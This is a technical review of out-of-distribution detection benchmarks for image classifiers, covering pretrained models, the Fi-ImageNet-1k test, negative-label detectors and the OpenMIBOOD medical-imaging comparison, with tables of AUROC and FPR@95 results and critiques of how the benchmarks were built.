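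In version 1.5, near-OOD and far-OOD AUROC on ImageNet are roughly correlated across methods, so a method that does very badly on one group seldom does well on the other. The correlation is less informative about competitive methods, since eight detectors beat MSP only on the far sets.

Changing the known images can also change how the methods rank. In full-spectrum detection, which counts corrupted and restyled photographs of known classes as known, MSP's near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet falls from 76.0% to 60.8%. GradNorm's falls from 73.0% to 62.7%, so it moves from three points behind MSP to about two points ahead.

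The choice of network matters at least as much. SCALE is among the best methods for a ResNet-50, but when Hassan and colleagues ran it on Swin-B, it accepted 97.6% of the images in five far sets as known, and its AUROC was 28.5%, well below chance. On ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional network, its FPR@95 was 49.0%, better than MSP's 78.1%.

### Tuning on novel images

The 2021 comparison also tested ODIN and Mahalanobis distance with settings chosen using novel images. With all the training data, the win counts barely changed. With a tenth of it, ODIN's wins over MSP rose from 13 of the 16 pairs to all 16, and those of Mahalanobis distance rose from seven to ten. These extra wins make the comparison look more conclusive, but they depend on access to novel images, which a deployed system seldom has.

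The separate validation images in version 1.5 prevent direct leakage, but they come from the same collections as some of the test images. For CIFAR, 1,000 validation images come from Tiny ImageNet, one of the near sets, and for ImageNet, 1,763 come from OpenImage-O, one of the far sets. Tuning on these images may therefore favour near-OOD detection on CIFAR and far-OOD detection on ImageNet, although Zhang and colleagues don't measure the effect.

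The choice of novel images affects results more when a method trains on them. Outlier exposure has the highest near-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-100, at 88.3%, but only 81.4% on the far sets, where several methods without extra data do better. Zhang and colleagues attribute this gap to its training images, which resemble Tiny ImageNet. In the 2022 version, the extra images were the whole Tiny ImageNet training set, which also shows some CIFAR classes. Between that version and version 1.5, outlier exposure rose from 76.4% to 94.8% on CIFAR-10's near sets, and a related method, MCD, rose from 25.7% to 91.0%. The cleaner training images probably explain much of the increase, since a network trained to give uncertain predictions for pictures of dogs will also reject dogs from the known classes.

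Li and colleagues show in a small experiment that the benefit can be narrow. They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with a third class for "anything else" that contained cups and skyscrapers. The network classified bottles and cans as "anything else", but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than cups.

### Do detectors answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues argue that a classifier trained only on known classes is the wrong tool for detecting new ones, because its features and logits measure something other than whether an input is novel. This is a more radical conclusion than that better test sets are needed.

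Their evidence includes the network trained on planes, cats and trucks, which had an AUROC of only 53.7% for dogs, and the linear classifier that still made errors after seeing both known and novel features. Better scoring rules can't recover information that the features lack. The feature directions that help with one novel set can hurt with another, so nobody can choose them well without novel examples.

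The linear classifier is weaker evidence than Li and colleagues suggest. They call its remaining error irreducible for any method based on features, but its boundary can only be flat. Nearest-neighbour and Mahalanobis scores produce curved boundaries, so a better rule might separate images that the linear classifier confuses.

To test logit-based detectors, Li and colleagues used ImageNet photographs that show several known objects, which leaves the network unsure which label to give. The detectors separated these known inputs from ImageNet-OOD images with an AUROC of only about 60%. The paper's second example, the "striped" images in Textures, is less convincing. All the logit-based detectors were close to chance on these images, which Li and colleagues count as confident mistakes. But the NINCO audit found that many of the images show zebras, a known class, so confidence is often the right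 response.

It might seem better to model the known data directly and flag whatever is improbable. Li and colleagues reject this too, with an example in one dimension. Known values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and novel values follow one with mean 2 and the same spread. A perfect model of the known data flags values far from 0 in either direction. For a known value x and a novel value u, its AUROC is P(|x| < |u|). That condition holds when u − x and u + x have the same sign. The two quantities are independent, and each is positive with probability 0.921, so

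AUROC = 0.921² + 0.079² = 85.5%.

A badly wrong model that puts the centre of the known data far below 0 ranks values only by how low they are. Its AUROC is P(x < u), or 92.1%, which makes it a better detector than the model that describes the known data more accurately.

The best reply to their argument is that flagging whatever is unusual is a sensible hedge when nobody knows which side the novel values will fall on. In the same example, if the novel values had a mean of −2 instead, the perfect model would still score 85.5%, but the wrong one would fall to 7.9%. The wrong model scored higher before only because its error happened to be in the direction away from the novel values.

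Li and colleagues want methods that estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. By Bayes' rule, that probability depends on how likely the input would be under the novel distribution, which is unknown. Any detector, including those Li and colleagues want, therefore has to make some assumption about that likelihood.

A detector can also be useful when it measures something other than novelty, provided that what it measures usually tracks novelty. Hendrycks and Gimpel claimed only that a low softmax probability tends to accompany novelty. A network with three classes is an extreme case, since a network trained to separate a thousand must learn many more features, and some of these will also distinguish new objects. Li and colleagues accept that training on many classes generally helps, although they found that even very large networks kept some of the same errors.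 Their argument is strongest as a warning about generalisation. A high score on one novel set shows that what the detector measures happened to track novelty in that set, and gives limited reason to expect the same elsewhere.

### Why easy tests are still useful

Far sets are nearly saturated and make new methods look better than they are. The strongest reason to keep them in a benchmark is that detectors sometimes fail on inputs that look trivial. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that some detectors that do well on natural photographs fail NINCO's synthetic "unit tests", such as plain black frames, which an operator would expect any detector to catch.

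OpenOOD contains similar failures. On ImageNet-200, RankFeat, which removes the dominant pattern from the features, has an AUROC of 56.9% on the near sets and 38.2% on the far ones. The far score is below the 50% expected by chance, so RankFeat tends to rate the far images, which include plants and textures, as more familiar than the known classes. A test with only near sets would show that the detector is weak but would miss this reversal. Outlier exposure helped Li and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network on most novel sets, but not on handwritten digits, which are among the images in the suite least similar to CIFAR photographs. SCALE's failure on Swin-B also occurred on far sets.

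A detector that accepts 5% of the images in each of nineteen sets and every image in a twentieth set of black frames has an average FPR@95 of 9.75%, which looks respectable. Counting failed tests, as Bitterwolf and colleagues do, would expose the failure on black frames. It also avoids rewarding a detector for improving from 99.2% to 99.4% on an easy set. Difficulty levels like those of Galil and colleagues would miss the failure because even their easiest level consists entirely of ImageNet photographs.

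## Pretrained models and the Fi-ImageNet-1k test

Near-OOD scores rose sharply in 2021, mainly because researchers changed the network that the detector relied on. The best published AUROC on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, a standard near-OOD pair, had been about 85%. In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) reached 96% with the Mahalanobis score from 2018. They took a vision transformer already trained to classify ImageNet-21K (pretraining) and trained it further on CIFAR-100 (fine-tuning).

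Four of their networks, all pretrained on ImageNet-21K, gave these AUROCs:

| Network | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | MSP | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 87.0% | 81.2% | 81.7% |
| Larger ResNet | 91.6% | 83.7% | 90.1% |
| Vision transformer | 91.0% | 91.9% | 95.5% |
| Transformer on top of a ResNet | 91.7% | 92.1% | 96.2% |

Pretraining alone doesn't explain the jump, since the pretrained ResNet-50 scored below the old record. All the networks in Balachandran's 2026 audit had been pretrained on ImageNet, yet with at least one of them, no ordinary detector reached 65% on this pair. With a suitable network, though, the test was close to solved. Fort and colleagues tried an easier version of the task themselves, in which they only had to remember the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and roughly estimated human performance at 96%.

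### Did pretraining cover the novel classes?

The "novel" classes in this test include dogs, birds, ships and trucks, all of which have labelled pictures in ImageNet-21K. When a network is pretrained on one set of classes and fine-tuned on another, it is unclear which set should define what counts as novel. Trucks, for example, are not among the fine-tuned classifier's labels, but they were in its pretraining data.

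Bitterwolf and colleagues looked for an effect of this exposure in NINCO. They reported results separately for the classes that overlap with ImageNet-21K and for those that do not. Their tables include seven network designs with and without ImageNet-21K pretraining. Averaged over the seven, pretraining lowered FPR@95 by this many points:

| Detector | Classes in ImageNet-21K | Other classes |
|---|---|---|
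| MSP | 13.9 | 7.1 |
| Mahalanobis | 13.5 | 21.2 |
| Best detector for each network | 18.3 | 19.1 |

With MSP, pretraining helped more on the classes it had covered in all seven designs. With Mahalanobis distance, the pattern reversed. With the best detector for each network, the gains were almost equal for covered and uncovered classes, so pretraining seems to help mostly by improving features in general. However, one of the two groups has only nine classes, too few to rule out a moderate effect of exposure, and the groups also differ in difficulty.

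A more direct test is to repeat the pretraining without the novel classes. *OpenPatch* (2023) did this for 3D objects, removing every class related to the test, and performance fell only slightly. *Cross-domain Open-world Discovery* (2024), which sorts unlabelled images into known and new categories, also found only a marginal difference on a set of office objects. Even these small drops might be due to having less training data rather than to not having seen the novel classes. *OV-VG* (2023), which locates objects from a description, however, reports a substantial gain from pretraining data that included its "novel" categories, though the gain could also come from the extra data.

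In Fort and colleagues' experiment with bacterial DNA, the known classes were bacteria discovered before 2011, and the novel test classes were bacteria discovered after 2016. They pretrained a transformer on unlabelled sequences that did not include the test classes. With the Mahalanobis score, it reached an AUROC of 77.5%, compared with 64.8% for an earlier convolutional network. Part of that gain may come from the change of network, but none can come from pretraining on the novel classes.

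### When exposure makes detection harder

Familiar objects can also be harder to flag. Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Pre-trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?*, kept pretrained networks fixed and trained only a new final layer on CIFAR-100. Their familiar novel images came from 30 ImageNet classes. The networks had learned from other pictures of the same classes, either with labels or with methods that use none, such as iBOT and DINO. These are the AUROCs of MSP on a small vision transformer:

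| Pretraining | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | Novel: CIFAR-10 | Novel: familiar ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| With labels | 75.7% | 75.7% | 89.5% |
| iBOT | 78.5% | 74.4% | 55.5% |
| DINO | 76.5% | 73.3% | 56.6% |

The three networks are about equally good on CIFAR-10, but on the familiar classes the two pretrained without labels are barely better than chance. Miyai and colleagues explain this by how each kind of pretraining arranges the features. Pretraining with labels groups pictures of the same class together, so a familiar novel class forms a compact group that the new final layer can leave outside the known classes. Without labels, the pictures are more scattered, and some fall among those of the known classes.

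They propose measuring the distance to the nearest training images in the pretrained features and ignoring the new final layer. On CIFAR, this gave suspiciously high AUROCs of at least 99.9%. The known images were enlarged from 32 pixels across, while the novel ones were full-size photographs, so the detector may have responded to sharpness. When the known classes came from Caltech-101, a set of ordinary photographs, the AUROC was between 96.2% and 98.6%. In this test, the distance method did no better than MSP on the transformer pretrained with labels.

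More pretraining data doesn't necessarily help. CLIP, a model that matches images to text, learned from 400 million captioned images from the web. Müller and Hein (2024) tested 296 vision transformers on NINCO in *How to train your ViT for OOD Detection*. The Mahalanobis score reached an FPR@95 below 30% with ImageNet-21K pretraining, but its FPR@95 was often above 90% with CLIP pretraining, even though CLIP's data probably covered more of the novel classes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Relative Angles* (2024) also found that ImageNet-21K pretraining generally helped on NINCO.

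The learning rate used in fine-tuning, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, also affects detection. Müller and Hein tested published ImageNet-21K networks that other researchers had fine-tuned at two learning rates. With the lower rate, the Mahalanobis detector usually caught nearly all the synthetic images in NINCO's unit tests, but with the higher rate it always missed at least 30%. The two versions could have similar accuracy, so the classifier's ordinary test results would not alert a user to the problem.

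### What a high score means for a pretrained model

These results may mean that tests such as CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 no longer measure novelty. A network that learned about trucks in pretraining only has to separate them from the known classes. It has no such help with a newly discovered species or a product newer than its pretraining data.

The tests can also be read as measuring what deployed systems can do. Most developers now start from a pretrained network, and many unexpected inputs are ordinary things. A selfie uploaded to a food app doesn't match any of the app's dishes, but a network pretrained on web images has probably been trained on similar pictures. Miyai and colleagues argue that such inputs will become more common as pretraining sets grow, and that malicious users could choose them.

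The second reading suits the food app, and the first suits a survey looking for undescribed species. The NINCO and DNA results suggest that pretraining also helps with classes it did not cover, and so that memory doesn't fully explain the high scores. But a score on covered classes doesn't show how much pretraining would help the species survey. Sorting novel classes by date, as in the DNA test, would give a better estimate.

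### Building Fi-ImageNet-1k

Fi-ImageNet-1k is much harder for pretrained models than earlier tests. Some of the 50,000 validation images in ImageNet-1K are mislabeled, and some of those show nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. Rozumnyi and colleagues found the test's novel images among these. For example, a photograph of a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish, was labeled "electric ray".

They started from ReImageNet, an earlier project that had relabelled the whole validation set. Its annotators had marked 474 images as showing no ImageNet class and another 2,123 as uncertain. For each of these 2,597 images, the new annotators had five kinds of evidence:

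- a description by GPT-5.4, a model from OpenAI
- the results of a reverse image search
- the original ImageNet label
- the known classes that an image-text model ranked closest
- known classes that people often confuse with the original label

Two annotators first judged every image independently as novel, known or ambiguous. To call an image novel, an annotator had to name what it showed and find no known object anywhere in it. The team accepted all judgments the two agreed on. A third annotator then joined them to discuss the remaining images, and any image on which the three could not agree counted as ambiguous.

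| ReImageNet's mark | Images | Novel | Known | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ImageNet class | 474 | 205 | 197 | 72 |
| Uncertain | 2,123 | 450 | 765 | 908 |
| Total | 2,597 | 655 | 962 | 980 |

Forty-two percent of the images that ReImageNet had placed outside ImageNet actually showed a known class. Even careful annotators make many mistakes when choosing among 1,000 labels, so a few of the final 655 images may also be mislabeled.

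Of the 655 images, 358 show something closely related to the class in their original label, such as a black-footed cat labelled as a lynx or a concert tuba labelled as a French horn. Others are less closely related, such as a cloudy sky labelled "wool". Animals make up 58% of the set, whereas ImageNet-OOD has none. The novel images also went through the same collection process as the known ones, so a detector can rely less on differences in style.

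### Results for ordinary classifiers

The table compares a ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet-1K alone, with EVA02-L, whose pretraining included ImageNet-21K. Rozumnyi and colleagues ran 21 detectors on each network, and the figures are the lowest FPR@95 on each test set:

| Test set | ResNet-50 | EVA02-L |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 31.4% | 1.2% |
| NINCO | 59.4% | 16.9% |
| ImageNet-OOD | 64.1% | 18.8% |
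| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 80.2% | 65.0% |

The stronger network removes more than 70% of the errors on each of the older sets but only 19% on Fi-ImageNet-1k, where it still accepts almost two thirds of the new images as known. Judging progress by NINCO would make it seem that pretrained models had nearly solved the problem.

The difficulty isn't specific to EVA02-L. Across 30 classifiers with 5 million to 6.7 billion parameters, the lowest FPR@95 was 64.4%. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K helped each of the seven network designs from the NINCO comparison, but by an average of only 4.7 points, compared with 18 to 19 points on NINCO. The NINCO figures use fewer detectors and average over classes instead of images, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

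### Detectors that use the names of novel classes

Image-text models such as CLIP allow another kind of detector. These models turn images and phrases into vectors of length one, and training makes an image's vector similar to its caption's. To classify an image, the model compares the image's vector with the vector of each known class name and picks the closest class. A negative-label detector adds a list of names for things outside the known classes.

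Let h(x) be the vector of image x and t the vector of a name. The similarity of the two becomes

a(x, t) = exp(h(x)·t / 0.01),

where dividing by 0.01 magnifies small differences. Let A be the sum of a(x, t) over all known names and B the sum over all negative names. The score is

S(x) = A / (A + B).

The score is close to 1 when the image fits a known name much better than any negative name, and close to 0 in the opposite case.

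In a made-up example, a photograph of a black-footed cat has a similarity h(x)·t of 0.30 to "lynx", the only known name that comes close. The score depends on which negative name is available:

| Negative name | Similarity to the image | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| Sand cat | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Black-footed cat | 0.33 | 0.05 |

"Cloud" doesn't help because the picture looks much more like a lynx. The correct name gives the lowest score, but the name of another small wild cat also works fairly well.

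Fort and colleagues introduced the idea in 2021. CLIP had an AUROC of 69.5% on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 when it used only the names of the known classes, and 94.7% when they added the ten CIFAR-10 names. For house numbers, adding the single word "number" raised the AUROC from 93.1% to 99.7%. In both cases they took the negative names from the test, which users can do only if they know the novel classes in advance.

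Later methods choose the names without looking at the novel images. NegLabel takes them from WordNet and keeps the words least similar to any known class. Rozumnyi and colleagues instead asked GPT-5.4 for 20 things that people could easily confuse with each known class, which gave about 19,600 names. As a limiting case, they also used the 522 true names of the novel classes. These are the FPR@95 figures on Fi-ImageNet-1k for SigLIP2-g, a large image-text model, and the average for eight such models:

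| Negative names | SigLIP2-g | Average of eight models |
|---|---|---|
| None (best of seven scores) | 71.8% | 77.8% |
| WordNet | 68.9% | 74.6% |
| Generated by GPT-5.4 | 51.3% | 58.6% |
| True novel names | 6.0% | 13.8% |

Without negative names, SigLIP2-g does worse than EVA02-L. With the generated names it does much better, although it still accepts half of the novel images.

The best list of names depends on the kind of novelty. On iNaturalist plants, the eight models had an average FPR@95 of 1.2% with WordNet names but 40.4% with generated ones. WordNet contains many plant names, but few lookalikes of ImageNet classes are plants. On NINCO, the average was 44.9% with WordNet names, 50.4% with generated names and 40.7% with both. Adding the WordNet names to the generated ones did not help on Fi-ImageNet-1k.

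### What the true names reveal

The fall to 6.0% shows that SigLIP2-g's features already contain most of the information needed to separate these novel images from the known ones. The detector lacks a good guess about what the novel images will be. Bitterwolf and colleagues found something similar with pictures of Galápagos fur seals, which their best detector almost always accepted as known. A vision transformer trained to classify ImageNet-21K, which has a class for fur seals, labelled 92% of the same pictures correctly and only 6% as sea lions.

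A few images of the novel classes can serve the same purpose as the classes' names. When Fort and colleagues trained a final layer on the known data plus one image from each CIFAR-10 class, AUROC on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 rose from 96% to 98.7%. Ten images per class raised it to 99.5%.

How much this helps depends on whether a user can list the novel objects likely to appear. The maker of a wildlife app can add the names of every mammal in the region, but nobody can list objects that don't exist yet. A long list can also hurt detection, because each added name that resembles a known class lowers the scores of images of known classes, and the threshold has to drop to keep accepting 95% of them. That may be why the average FPR@95 on Fi-ImageNet-1k rose from about 59% to 60.9% when Rozumnyi and colleagues expanded the generated list from 20–40 names per class to an average of 74.

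The 6.0% is lower than a real system could expect, even with a list that covered everything. The 522 true names contain no irrelevant entries, whereas a complete list would have many thousands. The annotators also kept only images whose content they could name, which favors a detector that works by names. The generated list may have a smaller advantage of the same kind, because GPT-5.4 wrote both the list and the image descriptions that the annotators had read.

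Li and colleagues adjust the model instead of searching for better names. Their method, SynOOD, trains on artificial images close to the known classes. They argue that images near the boundary tend to match known names because a list of words covers the space of possible images only thinly. To make the artificial images, SynOOD gradually replaces the main object in a training photograph, for example by turning a panda into the bamboo around it. It then moves the vectors of some negative names closer to these images.

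### Is the test harder than everyday use?

ImageNet's builders collected pictures for each class and had human labellers check them. The 655 images in Fi-ImageNet-1k passed that check with a wrong label, so the set excludes ordinary pictures of new things that nobody would mistake for a known class. The 65.0% is therefore an error rate for unusually confusing images and probably overstates how hard it is to detect everyday novel inputs.

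A rough calculation shows by how much. Suppose a share q of everyday novel inputs are as confusing as these images and the rest resemble NINCO. With EVA02-L and the length-normalised Mahalanobis score, which was best on both sets, the overall rate would be

FPR@95 = 65.0q + 16.9(1 − q).

If q is 10%, the result is 21.7%. Nobody has measured q, but it surely varies by application. It would be high for an app that identifies mammals and low for one that sorts household waste.

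The less subtle labelling mistakes, which don't involve close relatives, are also hard to detect. Rozumnyi and colleagues report results for close relatives separately, using the softmax score of the image-text models without negative names. The average FPR@95 was 83.1% on close relatives and 75.6% on the remaining images. The second figure is still well above the 60.9% for NINCO.

The classifiers' training data may contain the same mistakes. ImageNet's training images went through a similar process, and if 1.3% of them are novel, as in the validation set, that is about 16,000 of the 1.2 million. Some training images labelled "lynx" may then show black-footed cats. A classifier that has learned to label these cats as lynxes will confidently do the same with a new one, and the test will count this as a detection failure even though it partly reflects bad training labels. Rozumnyi and colleagues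 do not test this. Researchers could do so by finding and removing training images of the 522 novel classes, then retraining the classifiers.

### Images chosen to fool one network

ImageNet-O has a narrower selection bias. Its 2,000 images were chosen because they misled a ResNet-50, so they are not necessarily hard for other networks.

The 2026 results support this. For a ResNet-50, the best FPR@95 was 69.2% on ImageNet-O and 59.4% on NINCO, a difference of 9.8 points. For EVA02-L, the rates were 18.0% and 16.9%, a difference of 1.1 points. Comparing a new network with a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-O therefore exaggerates the new network's advantage.

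Fi-ImageNet-1k does not have this bias towards one network, because its images were selected through human error. They are hard for every classifier tested, including designs that did not exist when ImageNet's labellers made those errors.

### Choosing the best of 21 detectors

The headline results for EVA02-L all use whichever detector did best on the test images. This makes the figures too low, because the best score among many detectors is usually due partly to chance. If all 21 detectors were equally good and their errors independent, the best measured rate would be about 1.9 standard errors below the true rate, or 3.5 points with 655 images. The real bias is smaller because the detectors are all tested on the same images, so their scores tend to be off in the same direction. Correcting the bias would support the paper's main claim, since it would make Fi-ImageNet-1k look slightly harder.

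Choosing a new winner for each test set has a larger effect. For EVA02-L, ViM was the best detector on iNaturalist plants, the length-normalised Mahalanobis score was best on NINCO, and NECO, which also uses the features, was best on ImageNet-OOD. A deployed system normally has one detector. Someone who chose NECO for its 18.8% on ImageNet-OOD would get 71.8% on Fi-ImageNet-1k, which is worse than plain MSP's 70.5%.

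Choosing the best method separately for each benchmark also exaggerates the differences between benchmarks. With methods chosen this way, Fi-ImageNet-1k is 16.8 points harder than the next hardest benchmark. When Rozumnyi and colleagues used one variant of the Mahalanobis score for every benchmark, the gap shrank to 12.0 points.

Rozumnyi and colleagues also used the test images to choose some of the settings for negative names. They used 5,000 WordNet words instead of NegLabel's usual 10,000 because the shorter list did better on Fi-ImageNet-1k for seven of the eight models. They settled on 20 generated names per class after finding that more brought no further gain on the same images. Neither choice could explain the 16-point difference between the two lists, but both make the reported rates a little optimistic. A researcher could avoid the problem by choosing the detector and its settings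 on another set, such as NINCO, and then running Fi-ImageNet-1k once. For EVA02-L, this would have meant choosing the length-normalised Mahalanobis score, with the same result of 65.0%.

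## Medical images: the OpenMIBOOD comparison

A hospital that picks a detector from an ImageNet leaderboard assumes the ranking will hold for its own images. Gutbrod and colleagues tested that assumption with OpenMIBOOD. They ran 24 detectors, which other researchers had first tried on natural images, on three medical classifiers. Most of the detectors that lead on ImageNet did badly, and MSP was barely better than guessing.

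### Three classifiers and 14 datasets

The cell classifier works on small crops from tissue slides of one tumour type. It separates dividing cells from lookalikes and from everything else. The surgery classifier recognises six instruments in videos of gallbladder removals and has a seventh class for frames without an instrument. The brain classifier separates MRI scans of people with Alzheimer's disease from those of cognitively normal people.

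| | Cells | Surgery | Brain scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-OOD | Other tumour types, some from dogs | Other instruments and operations | Stroke, brain tumours, CT scans |
| Far-OOD | Cervical and breast cells with other stains | Bowel polyps, eye surgery | MRI scans of the heart and abdomen |
| Known test images | 251 | 427 | 181 |
| Classifier's F1 score | 81.9% | 80.1% | 73.7% |

Near-OOD images generally show a new disease, instrument or species, and most also come from different equipment. Far-OOD images come from another part of the body or another field of medicine. A third group shows the known classes, but taken with a different scanner or obscured by surgical smoke. These images would count as known in OpenOOD's full-spectrum setting, but Gutbrod and colleagues test whether detectors flag them as OOD.

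Some of the near-OOD images don't belong to a new class. The CT scans show people from the same study as the MRI scans, with the same diagnoses. Gutbrod and colleagues count them as near-OOD because brain shrinkage is harder to see on CT, so the classifier would probably be unreliable. The cell labels also remain valid for other tumours, since a dividing cell in a melanoma is still a dividing cell. Accepting such a cell does harm only if the classifier mislabels it. Researchers could check how often that happens, because the dataset has annotations for every tumour type.

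### The ImageNet leaders fall behind

The table shows AUROC on the near-OOD sets. The last column, from the same paper, uses OpenOOD's near-OOD sets for ImageNet. MDSEns is the full version of Lee and colleagues' Mahalanobis detector.

| Detector | Cells | Surgery | Brain scans | Medical average | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 55.9% | 50.2% | 53.5% | 53.2% | 76.0% |
| Maximum logit | 56.6% | 40.2% | 49.5% | 48.7% | 76.5% |
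| ASH | 56.0% | 40.2% | 76.5% | 57.6% | 79.6% |
| SCALE | 55.7% | 39.0% | 84.3% | 59.7% | 81.4% |
| Nearest neighbour | 61.6% | 55.4% | 97.7% | 71.6% | 71.1% |
| Mahalanobis | 63.2% | 76.5% | 96.2% | 78.6% | 55.4% |
| ViM | 62.7% | 81.1% | 98.4% | 80.7% | 72.1% |
| MDSEns | 91.8% | 97.1% | 99.5% | 96.1% | 54.5% |

SCALE has the highest score on ImageNet but trails ViM by 21 points on the medical average. The two versions of the Mahalanobis detector score near chance on ImageNet but place in the top half of the medical ranking. Gutbrod and colleagues conclude that feature-based detectors are better suited to medical images and logit-based detectors to natural ones. But results differ widely across the three tests in the medical average. ViM leads MSP by 45 points on brain scans and 31 on surgery, but by only 7 on cells.

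The FPR@95 results are similar, at 91.7% for MSP and 48.8% for ViM. These figures are the share of known images that a detector flags when it catches 95% of the novel ones. A detector that guessed at random would flag 95% of the known images, so using MSP saves almost no work. The paper's text is somewhat unclear about which inputs count as positives, but every FPR@95 on the cell tests is a multiple of 1/251, and there are 251 known images, so the rate must be measured over the known images.

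### More confident about unfamiliar instruments

One of the surgical near-OOD sets shows robotic instruments in kidney operations on pigs. Among frames the classifier labelled "grasper", its average confidence was 79% for known test frames and 94% for frames from the pig operations. MSP therefore tends to rate the robotic instruments as more familiar than the known ones, with an AUROC of 34.6%. The energy score's AUROC is even lower, at 14.4%.

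In the network's features, the robotic instruments lie close to the graspers. Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that the classifier tends to label an instrument as a grasper when it doesn't clearly fit another class. Detectors that use features instead of logits can still fail on these frames. The nearest-neighbour detector has an AUROC of only 40.9%, while Mahalanobis distance reaches 94.8% and ViM 91.7%. The latter two give extra weight to directions in which the known images hardly vary, and the robotic instruments probably differ from the graspers mostly in those directions.

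The known test frames may also be part of the problem. All 427 come from one operation absent from the training data, which could lower the classifier's confidence in them. The smoke tests support this explanation. Their frames come from five operations, four of which also supplied the training images. On frames with moderate smoke, MSP has an AUROC of 23.8%, so the classifier is usually more confident about a smoky frame than a clear one.

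Gutbrod and colleagues point out that the smoke is often faint and far from the instrument. That would explain an AUROC near 50%, but not one far below it. A more likely explanation is that the classifier had already been trained on images from the same operations. If so, the test understates how well detectors can detect smoke.

### When far-OOD is harder than near-OOD

On the surgical images, 19 of the 24 detectors have a lower AUROC on the far sets than on the near ones. ViM, for example, scores 81.1% on the near sets and 55.3% on the far sets. But all 24 detectors do better on the far sets for cells, and 22 do so for brain scans.

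| Surgical test set | Group | MSP | ViM | MDSEns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallbladder removal, other instruments | Near | 61.7% | 68.4% | 96.7% |
| Bowel surgery | Near | 54.2% | 83.3% | 94.8% |
| Robotic surgery on pigs | Near | 34.6% | 91.7% | 99.9% |
| Bowel polyps | Far | 28.5% | 50.0% | 100.0% |
| Eye surgery | Far | 36.6% | 60.6% | 97.0% |

The polyp images have a problem similar to that of the hayfields in Places. Of the 1,000 images, 990 show no surgical instrument, so the classifier's "no instrument" label is literally correct for them. The classifier assigns that label with more confidence than it has on known frames. A detector that treated the polyps like ordinary known images would score 50.0%, which is ViM's score.

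The eye-surgery videos may have the same problem. Gutbrod and colleagues removed the black frames at the start of each video, but they don't describe removing frames without instruments.

The builders used organ and type of operation to decide which images counted as "far" from the training data, but the classifier had learned only about instruments. A hospital might well want an alarm when the camera is in the wrong organ, but there is little reason to expect one from a detector built on an instrument classifier. The detector's failure on these images is weak evidence about how it would handle new instruments.

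### What MDSEns responds to

MDSEns looks like the solution, with a near-OOD average of 96.1% and the highest score on all three classifiers. It measures the Mahalanobis distance d at each of L layers and adds the distances up with weights:

S(x) = −(w₁d₁ + … + w_L d_L).

The detector needs examples of both known and novel images to choose the weights. Gutbrod and colleagues gave it validation images from every near-OOD dataset in the benchmark. The test images came from other slides, patients or videos but showed the same tumour types, diseases and instruments. Gutbrod and colleagues also tuned the other adjustable detectors on the validation images, but most of those have only one or two settings to adjust.

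The cell images make it possible to separate a new tumour from new equipment. Two of the seven near-OOD groups come from the same institute as the known images, with the same scanner and staining method. The other five differ in equipment or staining as well as tumour type. The table averages AUROC over the groups of each kind:

| Detector | New scanner, same tumour type | New tumour type, same scanner | Both new |
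|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 53.4% | 56.9% | 55.5% |
| Maximum logit | 54.2% | 57.6% | 56.2% |
| Mahalanobis | 58.6% | 58.1% | 65.3% |
| ViM | 59.7% | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| MDSEns | 99.2% | 72.6% | 99.5% |

MDSEns flags almost every image from a new scanner, whether or not the tumour is new. When only the tumour changes, its AUROC drops by 27 points. Its AUROC is still higher than those of the other detectors, but its weights were set using examples of those tumours. ViM's lead over MSP disappears in this column.

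Gutbrod and colleagues attribute the drop to the early layers, which are sensitive to changes in equipment. Fitting the weights probably increased this sensitivity, because five of the seven groups of novel cells also involved new equipment or staining. Gutbrod and colleagues also cite an earlier study of 3D scans in which simple statistics of image brightness worked about as well as deeper features.

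In *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested how much the weights depend on the examples by fitting them to one novel dataset at a time. Early layers got the most weight for some of the cell images, middle layers for some of the surgical images and late layers for ImageNet. The weights differed even between SSB-hard and NINCO, which share known data.

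Their own detector, PRISM, needs no novel examples. It rescales the features of several layers to length one and joins them into a single vector. It then finds the 512 directions in which the known data vary most. Its score is the Mahalanobis distance within those directions multiplied by the squared length of the part of the vector outside them.

On the three medical classifiers, PRISM averages an AUROC of 94.9%, compared with 98.4% for MDSEns and 85.4% for the next best detector. These averages include easy additions such as photographs of plants and textures, so they are not comparable with OpenMIBOOD's own averages. Krumpl and colleagues also average the tumour types together, so some of PRISM's success may come from detecting new scanners, as it does for MDSEns.

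### A new disease on the hospital's own scanner

When a hospital encounters a disease its classifier has never seen, the images still come from its usual scanner. The closest match in OpenMIBOOD is a new tumour type imaged on the same scanner. To detect 95% of the cells from one such tumour, MDSEns also had to flag 84.1% of the known cells as novel.

Suppose the hospital examines 10,000 cells and 100 of them come from the new tumour. MDSEns would catch 95 of these, but it would also flag about 8,320 familiar cells. Only 1.1% of the flagged cells would come from the new tumour, hardly more than the 1% expected from picking cells at random. A truly new disease could be even harder to detect, because the hospital would have no examples of it to use in fitting the weights.

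If the hospital bought a new scanner instead, the same detector could flag 95% of the new images while flagging fewer than 4% of the old ones. This is useful when the classifier is unreliable on the new images. But the hospital already knows it bought a scanner, and image files often record the device. Gutbrod and colleagues used such records to sort their brain scans. A detector is more useful when nobody has noticed the change, as with a gradual shift in staining.

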